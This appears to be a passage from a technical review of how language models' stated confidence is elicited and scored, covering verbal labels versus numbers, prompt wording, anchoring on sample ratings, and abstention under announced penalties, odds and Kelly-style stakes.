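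The paper analyses three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) separately from seven larger ones, and leaves out the smallest Gemma because its confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy. The appendix plots calibration and spread for each format in both groups, but the paper doesn't discuss the differences, and its recommendations don't include letters or words. Asking for the probability of being correct, from 0 to 1, helped small models most. Large models benefited most from a longer prompt that also asked for a probability from 0 to 1 and included five examples. With that prompt, confidence differed from accuracy by about 7 points on average.

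This isn't good evidence for decimals, because the probability prompt for small models differed from the basic percentage prompt in both number format and wording.

The conversion also affects any comparison between numbers and labels. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always chooses the top of the scale. Its ECE is 0.30 if the top is 100% and 0.20 if the top is "very high", which counts as 0.9. The label looks better calibrated although the model has done the same thing. Labels are at a disadvantage on spread because they allow at most five distinct values and their variance can't exceed 0.16, whereas the variance of percentages can reach 0.25.

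### What is "likely" worth?

Yang and colleagues divided the scale into fifths and placed each label at the midpoint of its fifth. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* spaced seven labels evenly from 0 to 1. "High" is therefore 0.7 in the first study and 0.83 in the second, and "very high" is 0.9 in the first and 1 in the second.

An invented example shows what such a choice can do. A model labels 100 answers:

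| Label | Answers | Correct | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 40 | 36 | 0.95 |
| Likely | 40 | 28 | 0.7 or 0.8 |
| About even | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

If "likely" counts as 0.7, the only gap is the five points at "almost certain", and ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If it counts as 0.8, a further ten-point gap on 40% of the answers raises ECE to 0.06 and the Brier score from 0.171 to 0.175. AUROC is 0.708 in both cases because the labels keep the same order.

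The number assigned to "likely" can still change what an operator does. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold for accepting an answer is 0.75. With "likely" set at 0.7, the operator sends all 40 "likely" answers to a reviewer. At 0.8, the operator accepts them, and the 12 errors among them cost as much as 48 reviews.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes three common ways to set the values: use people's ratings of the expressions, fit them on a small set of questions with known answers, or have another language model judge the expression in context.

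People have rated the probabilities that many expressions convey. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a 2022 meta-analysis of 35 expressions, spaced roughly evenly from "impossible" to "definite". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes an older synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions, in which different populations broadly agreed on most words, though notably not on "possible". Individuals still vary widely in how they interpret the same word.

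That variation matters if the label is meant for a reader. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore treats verbal confidence as a distribution over the probabilities that people might take it to mean. If readers' interpretations of a label have mean m and variance v, and answers with that label are correct with probability q, the expected squared error is

(m − q)² + v + q(1 − q)

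The first and last terms are the same as for a number, but using a word adds the variance v. If half the readers take "likely" to mean 0.6 and half take it to mean 0.8, v is 0.01, even if the average of 0.7 is exactly right.

A language model used as the judge may mix its own opinion into the other model's confidence rating. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work in which models translated probability words into numbers much as people do, but their prior beliefs about the statement distorted the result. A judge might therefore give "likely" a higher value when it already believes the claim.

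### Fitting the values without circularity

Setting each label's value to its observed accuracy, the most obvious solution, guarantees an ECE of zero when calibration is measured on the same answers. In the example, the values would be 0.90 for "almost certain", 0.70 for "likely" and 0.50 for "about even", and ECE on those 100 answers would be zero. The same method would also give zero if the model had chosen its labels at random.

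The numeric values for the labels have to come from a large enough set of other questions. If answers labelled "likely" are right 70% of the time, the accuracy in a sample of 40 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, so a sample of that size can barely distinguish 70% from 80%.

Tian and colleagues avoided the circularity by dividing each dataset into five parts, fitting the values on four and measuring ECE on the fifth, then rotating. They replaced a label's survey value with a fitted value if the label occurred at least once in the fitting questions, so a label that occurred exactly once would have received a value of 0 or 1.

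Fitted values may not carry over to other kinds of questions either. With one fixed set of survey values, GPT-4's labels had an ECE of 0.051 on trivia, 0.148 on science questions and 0.241 on common misconceptions. This suggests that the same label corresponded to different accuracy on different tests.

### Numbers against words in 2023

Tian and colleagues compared the two formats on five chatbots that are now out of date. One prompt asked for a guess and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, and another asked for a guess and an expression from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The survey values for the expressions came from 123 people on social media. The table averages the published ECEs over the three datasets. "Rescaled" numbers have all had the same correction applied, which was fitted on a fifth of the questions.

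| Model | Numbers | Rescaled numbers | Labels, survey values | Labels, fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.230 | 0.139 | 0.178 | 0.082 |
| GPT-4 | 0.192 | 0.093 | 0.147 | 0.055 |
| Claude 1 | 0.251 | 0.099 | 0.250 | 0.101 |
| Claude 2 | 0.207 | 0.080 | 0.235 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.218 | 0.097 | 0.209 | 0.048 |

Much of the large advantage that labels with fitted values have over the original numbers comes from the fitting. Rescaling the numbers removes all of the gap for Claude 1 and about 60% to 90% of it for the other four models. The correction for labels was also more flexible, with a separate value for each expression, and was fitted on four times as many questions. With survey values, which need no fitting, labels clearly beat the original numbers for only two of the five models.

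Numbers did somewhat better at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which depends on how well confidence ranks the answers and on overall accuracy. Numbers had a larger area than labels with survey values in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Fitting the values reduced the labels' area in 13 of the 15, presumably because it sometimes put the labels in the wrong order. The researchers concluded that models could express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words.

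### Tests on newer models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives a more recent comparison, in which six chat models rated all four options of each MMLU question, once using percentages and once using the seven labels.

| Model | ECE, percentage | ECE, labels | Brier, percentage | Brier, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
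| Qwen3 4B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Labels did better than percentages for five of the six models, but the scores are so poor that this is little reason to recommend them. Only a quarter of the options are correct, so a model that wrote 90% for every option would have an ECE of 0.65 and a Brier score of about 0.61, almost the same as Qwen3 4B's percentages. A model that always chose "high" would have an ECE of 0.58 and a Brier score of 0.52, only slightly worse than Qwen3 4B's labels. Switching from a constant 90% to a constant "high" would therefore account for most of Qwen3 4B's improvement, without any better judgement of the options. Llama 3.1 70B, which scored best with percentages, did worse with labels on both measures.

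Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report confidence in several formats and tested it on eight maths benchmarks and eight general ones. Their results allow a comparison of the formats by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the exact values of the labels.

| Format | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.736 | 0.177 | 0.642 | 0.241 |
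| Whole numbers 0–9 | 0.790 | 0.147 | 0.670 | 0.263 |
| Decimals 0.00–1.00 | 0.818 | 0.141 | 0.687 | 0.328 |

Finer scales separated right from wrong answers better on benchmarks of both maths, which the model had trained on, and general questions. On the general questions, the three labels had the lowest ECE but the worst AUROC.

When supervised training on confidence ratings came first, every format improved, and decimals in steps of 0.05 did almost as well as steps of 0.01 (an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.863 on maths). About 20 levels therefore seem to be enough for this model. The three labels also lost their advantage in ECE on general questions. The model was trained in each format, so these results may not predict what happens when an operator only changes the prompt of a model without this training.

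### Does a shorter list remove the ceiling?

A model that answers "very high" to everything has a ceiling rate of zero under Yang and colleagues' values, even though all its answers are at the top label, because that label is assigned 0.9, which is below the usual cut of 95 out of 100. The check for labels should therefore be the share of answers at the top label, whatever its assigned value, together with AUROC.

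A short list can make the problem worse by merging ratings that the model would otherwise keep apart. Suppose a model rates 40 answers at 100 (38 correct), 40 at 95 (32 correct) and 20 at 80 (10 correct). Its AUROC is 0.76. If it calls the first two groups "very high" and the third "high", its AUROC falls to 0.69. A person reviewing the least certain answers can no longer tell the group with 2 errors from the group with 8.

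Labels can help only if the model gives different labels to answers that it would have rated the same in numbers. Gemma 4 31B did this on MMLU-Pro, and its labels predicted which answers it would keep, though not necessarily which were right. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT and GPT-4 also chose lower labels on the misconception questions than on trivia or science, so their labels reflected at least large differences between tests. But lower confidence on a harder test doesn't help identify which answers on that test are wrong.

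There is little reason to switch to five labels if a model's percentages already vary. If a model writes 95 or 100 every time, labels are worth trying, preferably with several levels at the upper end.

### Numbers and words from people

In an eyewitness study, *A comparison between numeric confidence ratings and verbal confidence statements*, Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues (2024) had people rate their confidence in an identification on scales with 3, 6, 21 or 101 points. Here too, the finer ratings were better indicators of whether the identification was correct. This agrees with the ranking of formats in Wang and colleagues' results but differs from Tekin and Roediger's memory experiments, where the length of the scale made no difference.

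Seale-Carlisle and colleagues also used machine learning to predict accuracy from witnesses' verbal statements. The statements contained information that the numeric ratings didn't, so the researchers recommend collecting both. Unlike a choice between "high" and "very high", a statement can include details about what a witness remembers. The finding therefore supports analysing a model's explanation of its doubts more than it supports replacing a percentage with a label.

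It isn't clear that language models offer the same benefit. Ghosh and colleagues found only a weak correlation between integers and labels from the same models, which could mean that each format captures something different or that one of them is mostly noise. In Kumaran's commitment study, even a combination of numbers, labels and token probabilities predicted Gemma 4's correctness only modestly. An operator can test this for a particular model by collecting both ratings, fitting a combined score on one set of questions, and checking on another set whether it has a higher AUROC than the better single rating.

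## Wording, endpoint labels and example numbers in the prompt

The same model can give different ratings on the same 0–100 scale depending on the prompt. One prompt may ask for its "confidence" and another for "the probability that your answer is correct", or one may contain a sample reply with a number filled in. These details are easy to change, but a change that lowers the ratings doesn't necessarily make them more informative.

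### Confidence or probability

"Confidence" could mean a feeling of conviction or a readiness to stand by an answer, while an evaluator can check a probability of being correct against the results. Yang and colleagues compared prompts that asked for a score for how confident the model is, a confidence score that corresponds to the probability of being correct, or simply the probability of being correct. Asking simply for the probability helped small models most, while large models did best with a prompt that also included a longer description and five examples.

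The small-model comparison also switched from percentages to decimals. The benchmark does include prompts that all use a 0–1 scale and differ almost only in how they describe the number, but the paper only plots those results and doesn't report how much of the gain comes from the word "probability". Asking for a "probability" is still a sensible default, because the word names what the evaluator will measure.

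The benchmark also helps explain why Tian and colleagues had earlier found stated confidence fairly well calibrated while Xiong and colleagues had found it poorly calibrated. Yang and colleagues ran a prompt from each study on the same models, and Tian's gave better calibrated ratings, especially with large models. Tian's prompt asks for a probability from 0 to 1 and Xiong's for a confidence level from 0 to 100, so the prompts again differ in both wording and scale.

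Zhao and colleagues studied how wording affects the internal workings of the model Qwen2.5-3B. As in their main experiment, they replaced the model's wrong answers with correct ones and measured how much its preference for high numbers fell. They repeated this with three other confidence questions.

| Confidence question | Fall in preference for high numbers | Top ten components shared with the original |
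|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 3.35 | 6 |

The model's preference for high numbers depended on its own answer about three times as much when the question said "certain" as when it said "likely". Mostly the same components were responsible in both cases, so rewording the question seems to strengthen or weaken an existing mechanism rather than bypass it. A weak dependence on the answer doesn't mean that the ratings were low, since the model could have preferred high numbers for both answers.

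### How much rewording matters

Two studies seem to disagree about whether confidence ratings stay stable when the prompt is reworded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured robustness, defined as 1 minus the standard deviation of an answer's ratings across several prompts, averaged over all answers. Robustness was 0.986 across ten versions of the prompt that asks for the answer, counting only cases where the answer kept its meaning, and 0.913 across seven versions of the prompt that asks for the confidence rating. On a 100-point scale, these figures correspond to average standard deviations of 1.4 and 8.7 points.

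The seven versions differ in more than wording. Three ask for a probability, on scales of 0–1, 0–100% and 0–10. Two replace "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and the last two offer 13 verbal expressions, once as a plain list and once with letters. Suppose a model gives the top rating on all five numeric prompts and chooses "Very Good Chance", which counts as 0.8, on both verbal ones. Its spread is 9.0 points, even though the choice of noun made no difference. The "confidence" and "certainty" prompts also use different scales as printed, 0 to 1 and 0 to 10 respectively, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the noun.

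The correlations between prompts also suggest that the format matters more than the noun. Ratings from the numeric prompts correlated more strongly with each other than with those from the verbal prompts. Models of up to 32 billion parameters were the least consistent, especially with the lettered list.

High robustness isn't always a good sign, since a model that writes 95 every time gets a perfect score. On PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure facts, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 across answering prompts and an ECE of 0.61. The average can also hide large changes. In an example from Xia and colleagues, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under all ten answering prompts, but stated a confidence of 1 after five of them and 0 after the other five.

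The results in *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) seem more reassuring. In August 2026, Kale tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 factual questions, using two wordings to ask for confidence between 0 and 1. Under one wording, Kale told the models to rate their confidence in the answer, and under the other, to accompany the answer with a confidence score. Without web search, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude. With web search, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.86. Kale concludes that the ratings are reasonably stable.

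Both findings can be true, partly because Kale made a much smaller change. The noun and the scale stayed the same, so the test doesn't compare "confidence" with "probability". Correlation and robustness also measure different things. If one wording gives three answers ratings of 90, 80 and 70 and another gives them 75, 65 and 55, the correlation is 1. Robustness is only 0.925, and an operator who accepts answers rated 80 or higher would accept two of them under the first wording and none under the second. The reverse can happen at the ceiling, where ratings that vary only between 99 and 100 have almost perfect robustness but may not correlate at all.

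A correlation of 0.85 also leaves more than a quarter of the variation unshared. Some of that variation may not come from the wording, because the model answered afresh each time and may have changed its answer. Asking twice with the same wording would have shown how much the ratings vary anyway.

### What zero means

In Kale's main prompt, 0 means "completely uncertain" and 1 means "completely certain". In the numeric prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, 0 means the answer "has almost no chance of being correct". These labels define 0 differently. A model that is guessing on a true-or-false question has a 50% chance of being right, so it should write 0 under the first label and 50 under the second.

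ECE and the Brier score treat a 0 as a prediction that the answer is wrong, so they would penalise a model for following the first label correctly. This has little effect while nearly all ratings are above 80, but it would matter if a new format spread them out. Labelling the ends "certainly wrong" and "certainly correct" avoids the problem.

There is little direct evidence on whether endpoint labels move ratings away from the ceiling. Dai reversed the meanings of the endpoints for GPT-5.2, but only to check whether the gain from the 0–20 scale persisted.

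The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* also labels a point between the ends, with 70 as "moderately confident". The study used the same template for MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 4 31B almost always wrote 100, so the label at 70 evidently wasn't enough to get that model to use the middle of the scale.

### Telling the model what to consider

A prompt can also describe what the model should consider when rating its confidence. The longer description that Yang and colleagues tested lists the model's uncertainty about the prompt, the difficulty of the task and the model's knowledge. The combined prompt that worked best for large models includes this description, but it also changed several other things, so its success is weak evidence that the description helps.

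*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a more direct instruction, telling models to make their stated confidence reflect their token probabilities. Neither the average rating nor its correlation with those probabilities changed significantly. Models may be unable to read their own token probabilities, in which case they could not follow the instruction.

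Remarks unrelated to calibration raised the ratings, whether they were approving, critical or irrelevant. Approval raised them most. The ratings also became less closely related to the token probabilities. Anyone comparing two prompts should keep the surrounding text the same, because an extra sentence may raise the ratings whatever it says.

### Sample ratings

Examples in the prompt show the model the response format and that low ratings are allowed. The five-example prompt that Yang and colleagues used contains ratings of 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%, which they chose to cover most of the scale. The ratings also follow correctness to some extent. For instance, a correct answer about the value of a digit is rated 77%, while a wrong answer about why the Moon has no weather is rated 8%.

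Examples helped the large models and made the small ones considerably worse. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters, often copied its rating from one of the examples, so the researchers discarded every response whose rating matched an example. This filtering makes prompts with examples look better than they would in use, where an operator can't tell whether an 89 was copied. It also misses ratings that move toward an example without matching it.

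The five examples average 49%, far below what models usually write, so a pull toward them could look like better calibration. In the first section's example, 90 of the hundred answers were rated 95 and 10 were rated 80. If the examples pull every rating down by ten points, ECE falls from 0.135 to 0.035, but AUROC stays at 0.625 because the order of the ratings is the same.

This probably doesn't fully explain the combined prompt's success. With that prompt, GPT-4o's ratings for correct and incorrect answers separated clearly, which a uniform shift wouldn't produce. Across models, however, the resolution term of the Brier score rose only slightly.

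*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results from adding three examples to the confidence prompt for three open models. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Trivia, no examples | Trivia, three examples | Maths, no examples | Maths, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
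| GPT-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

Examples made the scores slightly better on grade-school maths and worse on trivia, where Olmo did worse than random numbers would have (0.275). The examples may have raised the ratings, which would help on maths problems that the models nearly always solve and hurt on trivia questions that they often get wrong. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

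### What counts as anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a model's reported number to move toward a number in the prompt. It is clearest when the number in the prompt carries no information about the question, because a sensible estimate should then ignore it. In the extreme case, called copying, the model repeats the number exactly. If the prompt instead includes relevant information, such as the model's 60% accuracy on similar questions, a move toward 60 may be reasonable.

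*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses an anchoring index that goes back to research on people. For confidence ratings, a simple version is

anchoring index = (average rating with high number − average rating with low number) / (high number − low number)

An index of 0 means the planted number had no effect, and 1 means the ratings moved as far as the number did.

No published experiments seem to have put different numbers in a confidence prompt and compared the ratings, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of estimate. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models from four families five management scenarios, each with and without an irrelevant number. In every model, the answers moved toward that number, by 16% of the response scale on average. More reasoning before the answer didn't reduce the effect. Telling the models to restate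 every number in the prompt before answering reduced it in all five scenarios, but only by 1.5% of the scale, and with so few scenarios the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work finding that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. If ratings behave the same way, a sample number may have little effect on a model that always writes 100, as with Gemma and the sample 70. It could distort ratings much more in a model that expresses real doubt.

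Results may also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. To demonstrate this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* created 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment by combining nine models with different personas, questions, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for outliers. A single test with one anchor therefore can't show that a model is immune to anchoring.

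### Testing a planted 95

A sample reply in the output format can easily introduce an example number by accident. The first version below does this, and the second requests the same format using placeholders.

| Part of the prompt | With a planted number | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Give your answer and the probability that it is correct. | Give your answer and the probability that it is correct. |
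| First line of the format | Answer: Paris | Answer: [your answer] |
| Second line of the format | Confidence: 95% | Confidence: [whole number from 0 to 100]% |

When the example number in a prompt is 95, copying is hard to detect because models answer 95 so often anyway. If the example were an unusual number such as 47, copying would be obvious.

Comparing these two prompts isn't enough to measure anchoring, because they also differ in the sample answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) has a better design, for estimates of quantities. It presents the same high and low numbers in two ways, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as coming from a reliable source. A version for confidence ratings could work like this:

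1. Collect the model's answers once, without any sample rating, and keep them fixed. The planted number then can't change the answer.
2. In a separate call, ask for a rating with the neutral prompt. Do this twice to see how much the ratings vary by themselves.
3. Ask again with a planted 37 and with a planted 83, described as random numbers that only illustrate the format. Keep every other word the same.
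4. Repeat step 3 with the same two numbers, this time described as the model's accuracy on similar questions.
5. Compute the anchoring index for each description, the share of ratings that exactly match the planted number, and the AUROC under each prompt.

Suppose the average rating is 82 when the random number is 37 and 89 when it is 83. The index is 7/46, or about 0.15. If the averages are 64 and 87 when the same numbers are described as past accuracy, the index is 23/46, or 0.50. The model is then responding to the information as well as to the digits, and the difference of 0.35 measures how much more its ratings move when the numbers are described as informative. If both indices were about 0.50, the description would make no difference and the change in ratings would look like plain anchoring.

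AUROC shows whether the change is useful. If including 37 as the example lowers the ratings of wrong answers more than those of correct ones, AUROC rises, perhaps because the example indicates that low numbers are acceptable. The example may then be worth keeping, even though the number was arbitrary.

A model at the ceiling may write 100 under every prompt, which gives an index of zero. With an open model, the evaluator can also check the token probabilities, where a shift would show an anchoring effect too weak to change the written number. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) does this for estimates other than confidence, comparing the probabilities of possible answers after an anchor of 10 and after an anchor of 65.

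Some small models don't follow the response format without an example. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL gave a readable answer and rating in all five trials when the prompt included the sample reply "Answer: pizza Confidence: 85", and in none when the researchers used either of two templates without an example. They chose the template with the example for this reason, but a model that copied the 85 every time would also have passed this test. If an example is unavoidable, the operator can vary its number at random between questions and check whether the ratings follow it.

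## Bets, odds and the option to pass

A model faces no penalty for writing 95, and most prompts don't define what a 95 would commit it to. A choice with stakes has a clearer meaning. If wrong answers lose points and passing does not, a model that tries to maximise its score should answer only when its probability of being right is above a threshold set by the payoffs. However, the stakes are imaginary, so the model may not take them into account.

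### What a decision to answer implies

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a pass scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

points from answering. That is more than zero only if p is above two thirds. If a wrong answer loses λ points instead of 2, the threshold is λ / (1 + λ), so the evaluator can put it wherever the ratings crowd:

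| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

One decision shows only whether the model's implied probability of being correct is above or below the threshold. Repeating the question with other penalties narrows the range. If a model answers when the penalty for an error is 4 points but passes when it is 9, its implied probability is between 80% and 90%.

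### Three formats on five Qwen models

Ghosh and colleagues compared this kind of decision with two ordinary ratings. They gave five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, six sets of 500 factual or mathematical questions. Each model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass with the payoffs above (+1, −2 and 0).

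The formats hardly agreed. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and decisions, and 0.25 between labels and decisions. The researchers had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

Most of the ratings were close to the ceiling, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or higher. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions they rated this highly, although 90% is well above the two-thirds threshold. The crowding near the ceiling kept the correlation down. Even if the models had also passed on every question they rated below 90, the correlation between passing and a rating below 90 would have been only about 0.50. But the crowding doesn't explain why the correlation was slightly below zero.

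The disagreement doesn't show that the decisions were better than the ratings, which would be true only if the models passed mainly on questions they would have got wrong. A single correlation across five models can also fail to show a relationship that exists within each model.

The low ECE and poor resolution described earlier apply to the recalibrated labels, not to the numbers or the decisions. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set behind those figures, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.50. A model that acted on it would have passed on every question in those nine, so good calibration would not have helped it choose which questions to answer.

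### Do announced penalties change decisions?

A model doesn't keep the points it wins, so the payoffs are only words in a prompt. They might affect the wording of the reply, or draw attention to the option to pass, without making the model's choice depend on its chance of being right. One way to test this is to change only the size of the penalty.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even on *Humanity's Last Exam*, and their stated confidence hardly changed either. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

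The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more on *Humanity's Last Exam*, this improved every model's penalty-adjusted score. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rose from −0.517 to −0.169, and GPT-5-nano from −0.688 to −0.004. However, passing on every question would have scored 0, higher than any of the ten models scored. So the models used their stated confidence poorly, and that confidence was also too high to support good decisions.

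Models often answer when they would do better to pass, but the arithmetic doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In one setting in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was never worse than answering. Models refused only 6% to 42% of graduate-level science questions, but they refused 93% to 99% of the time when the same payoffs applied to a pure gamble, such as picking one of four boxes.

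Wu and colleagues then split the task into three calls, one to answer, one to estimate confidence and one to decide. When an error lost 8 points and a correct answer gained 1, the split raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, though refusing every question would still have scored higher. In settings where guessing was worthwhile, the split lowered scores slightly.

The clearest support for the objection comes from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining, so answering had the higher expected score only when the probability of being correct was above t. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain"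 raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

The abstention rate was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5, so it had little room to rise. But without the extra line it had plenty of room, and it fell by 5.5 points when it should have risen. Paraphrasing the rule had a larger effect than changing the threshold, with one paraphrase producing 35% abstention and another 10%.

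Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a stronger response. They told four larger models to answer a multiple-choice question only if they were more than T% confident, with T from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and it was more likely to withhold answers with low token probabilities. In a related experiment without stated thresholds, the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed toward high confidence. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse at predicting correctness.

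So these decisions depend on some internal confidence signal, but they don't follow the stated threshold closely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, measured by recalibrated token probabilities, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Under the original prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases, and they used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

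It is hard to say why these results differ from Moon's, because the models were larger, the questions had answer options, and the prompt told the model to estimate its probability silently before deciding. Zong and colleagues also report better decisions about when to answer, but their prompt combined payoffs with a confidence rating and advice about honesty and humility, so the payoffs may not have caused the improvement.

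The objection therefore seems too strong as a claim about all models, but an evaluator can't assume that a model applies the threshold implied by the payoffs. If the payoffs are known, it is safer for the operator to apply the threshold. Moon tried this with recalibrated true-or-false probabilities. At a threshold of 0.5, this method led to answers on 46% of questions, with 71% accuracy. The "I abstain" prompt led to answers on only 7%, with 82% accuracy, and earned fewer points. But the recalibration has to fit the questions. When Moon fitted it on trivia and applied it to the often obscure PopQA questions at a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than always abstaining.

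### Why a quadratic score rewards the true probability

A payoff can also depend on a stated probability. Under the quadratic rule behind the Brier score, reporting a probability that differs from the real chance of being right raises the expected loss by the square of the difference. If the real chance is 70%, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

A simpler rule might set the penalty at 1 − p for a right answer and p for a wrong one. If the real chance of being right were 70%, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. The best report would be 100% for any answer more likely right than wrong, so a model that minimized its expected penalty would produce a ceiling effect.

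Reporting a probability under the quadratic rule amounts to making a series of answer-or-pass decisions at once, one for every threshold t between 0 and 1. At each threshold, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Someone who reports p answers at every threshold below p. The payoffs add up to p − p²/2 for a correct answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the training reward described earlier (2p − p² and −p²).

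The incentive to correct small errors is weak. Reporting 95% when the true probability is 90% adds only 0.0025 to the expected loss, so even a model optimising its score would have little reason to avoid a number it reports habitually. Training with such a score can at least change the model, whereas a prompt can only describe the score.

### Asking for fair odds

Odds are another way to state a probability. Odds of a to 1 on an answer correspond to a probability of a / (a + 1), so 1:1 means 50% and 4:1 means 80%. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models from 2024 for fair odds on their answers to 187 yes-or-no questions about causation. The prompt said that the other person could take either side of the bet. This gives a bettor a reason to offer honest odds, because the other person could exploit dishonest ones by taking the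 better side.

GPT-4o offered 1:1 on 55% of its answers, and on 81% when a shorter prompt just asked for fair odds. On a yes-or-no question, 1:1 should mean the model is guessing, but GPT-4o got about two thirds of the questions right. When asked to reconsider the answers on which it had offered 1:1 under the shorter prompt, it also kept 96% of them. The researchers suspect it misunderstood betting odds. GPT-4 Turbo always offered 1:1 or less, and Mistral Large 2 nearly always offered more.

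To compare the models, the researchers inverted any odds below 1, so that 1:4 became 4:1. This is reasonable if a model always picks the answer it thinks more likely, but it is still a guess about what the model meant. The published accuracies at high and low confidence allow a rough comparison with ordinary 0–100 ratings, treating each format as a signal with two levels:

| Model | Rated 95 or more | Odds above 2:1 | AUROC, ratings | AUROC, odds |
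|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 17% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 86% | 95% | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The differences are small and depend on the cuts, so neither format is clearly better. For GPT-4o, asking for odds mostly moved the crowding from the top of the scale to the middle.

### What the size of a stake means

A model could also choose how much to bet. At even odds, a stake of s on an answer that has probability p of being correct has an expected gain of s(2p − 1). A risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about expected gain, should therefore bet everything if p is above one half and nothing if it is below, so it would stake the same amount at 55% as at 99%.

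A bettor who wants the fastest long-run growth of a bankroll is more cautious, because losing everything ends the game. Betting a fraction f of the bankroll each time gives an average growth rate of

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly rule, and it gives a stake of 20% of the bankroll at a probability of 60%, and 90% at a probability of 95%. Many gamblers bet half of that to be safe. A stake of 20% could therefore mean 60% from a Kelly bettor or 70% from a half-Kelly bettor, and an evaluator who doesn't know the model's attitude to risk can't convert stakes into probabilities.

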